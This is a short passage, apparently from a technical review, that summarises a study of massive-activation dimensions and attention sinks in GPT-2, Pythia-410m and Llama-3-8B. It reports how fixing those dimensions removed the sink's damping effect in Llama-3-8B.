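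No published study appears to have run this whole test on hot dimensions. The closest is Li (2026), *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, which examined GPT-2, Pythia-410m and Llama-3-8B and set the criteria for its main conclusions in advance. In Llama-3-8B, holding three massive-activation dimensions at fixed values removed the attention sink and its damping effect, which normally limits how far attention can amplify differences between tokens. GPT-2 and Pythia-410m, which use LayerNorm instead of RMSNorm, also have the sink and the damping, but Li found that they produce both by other means.
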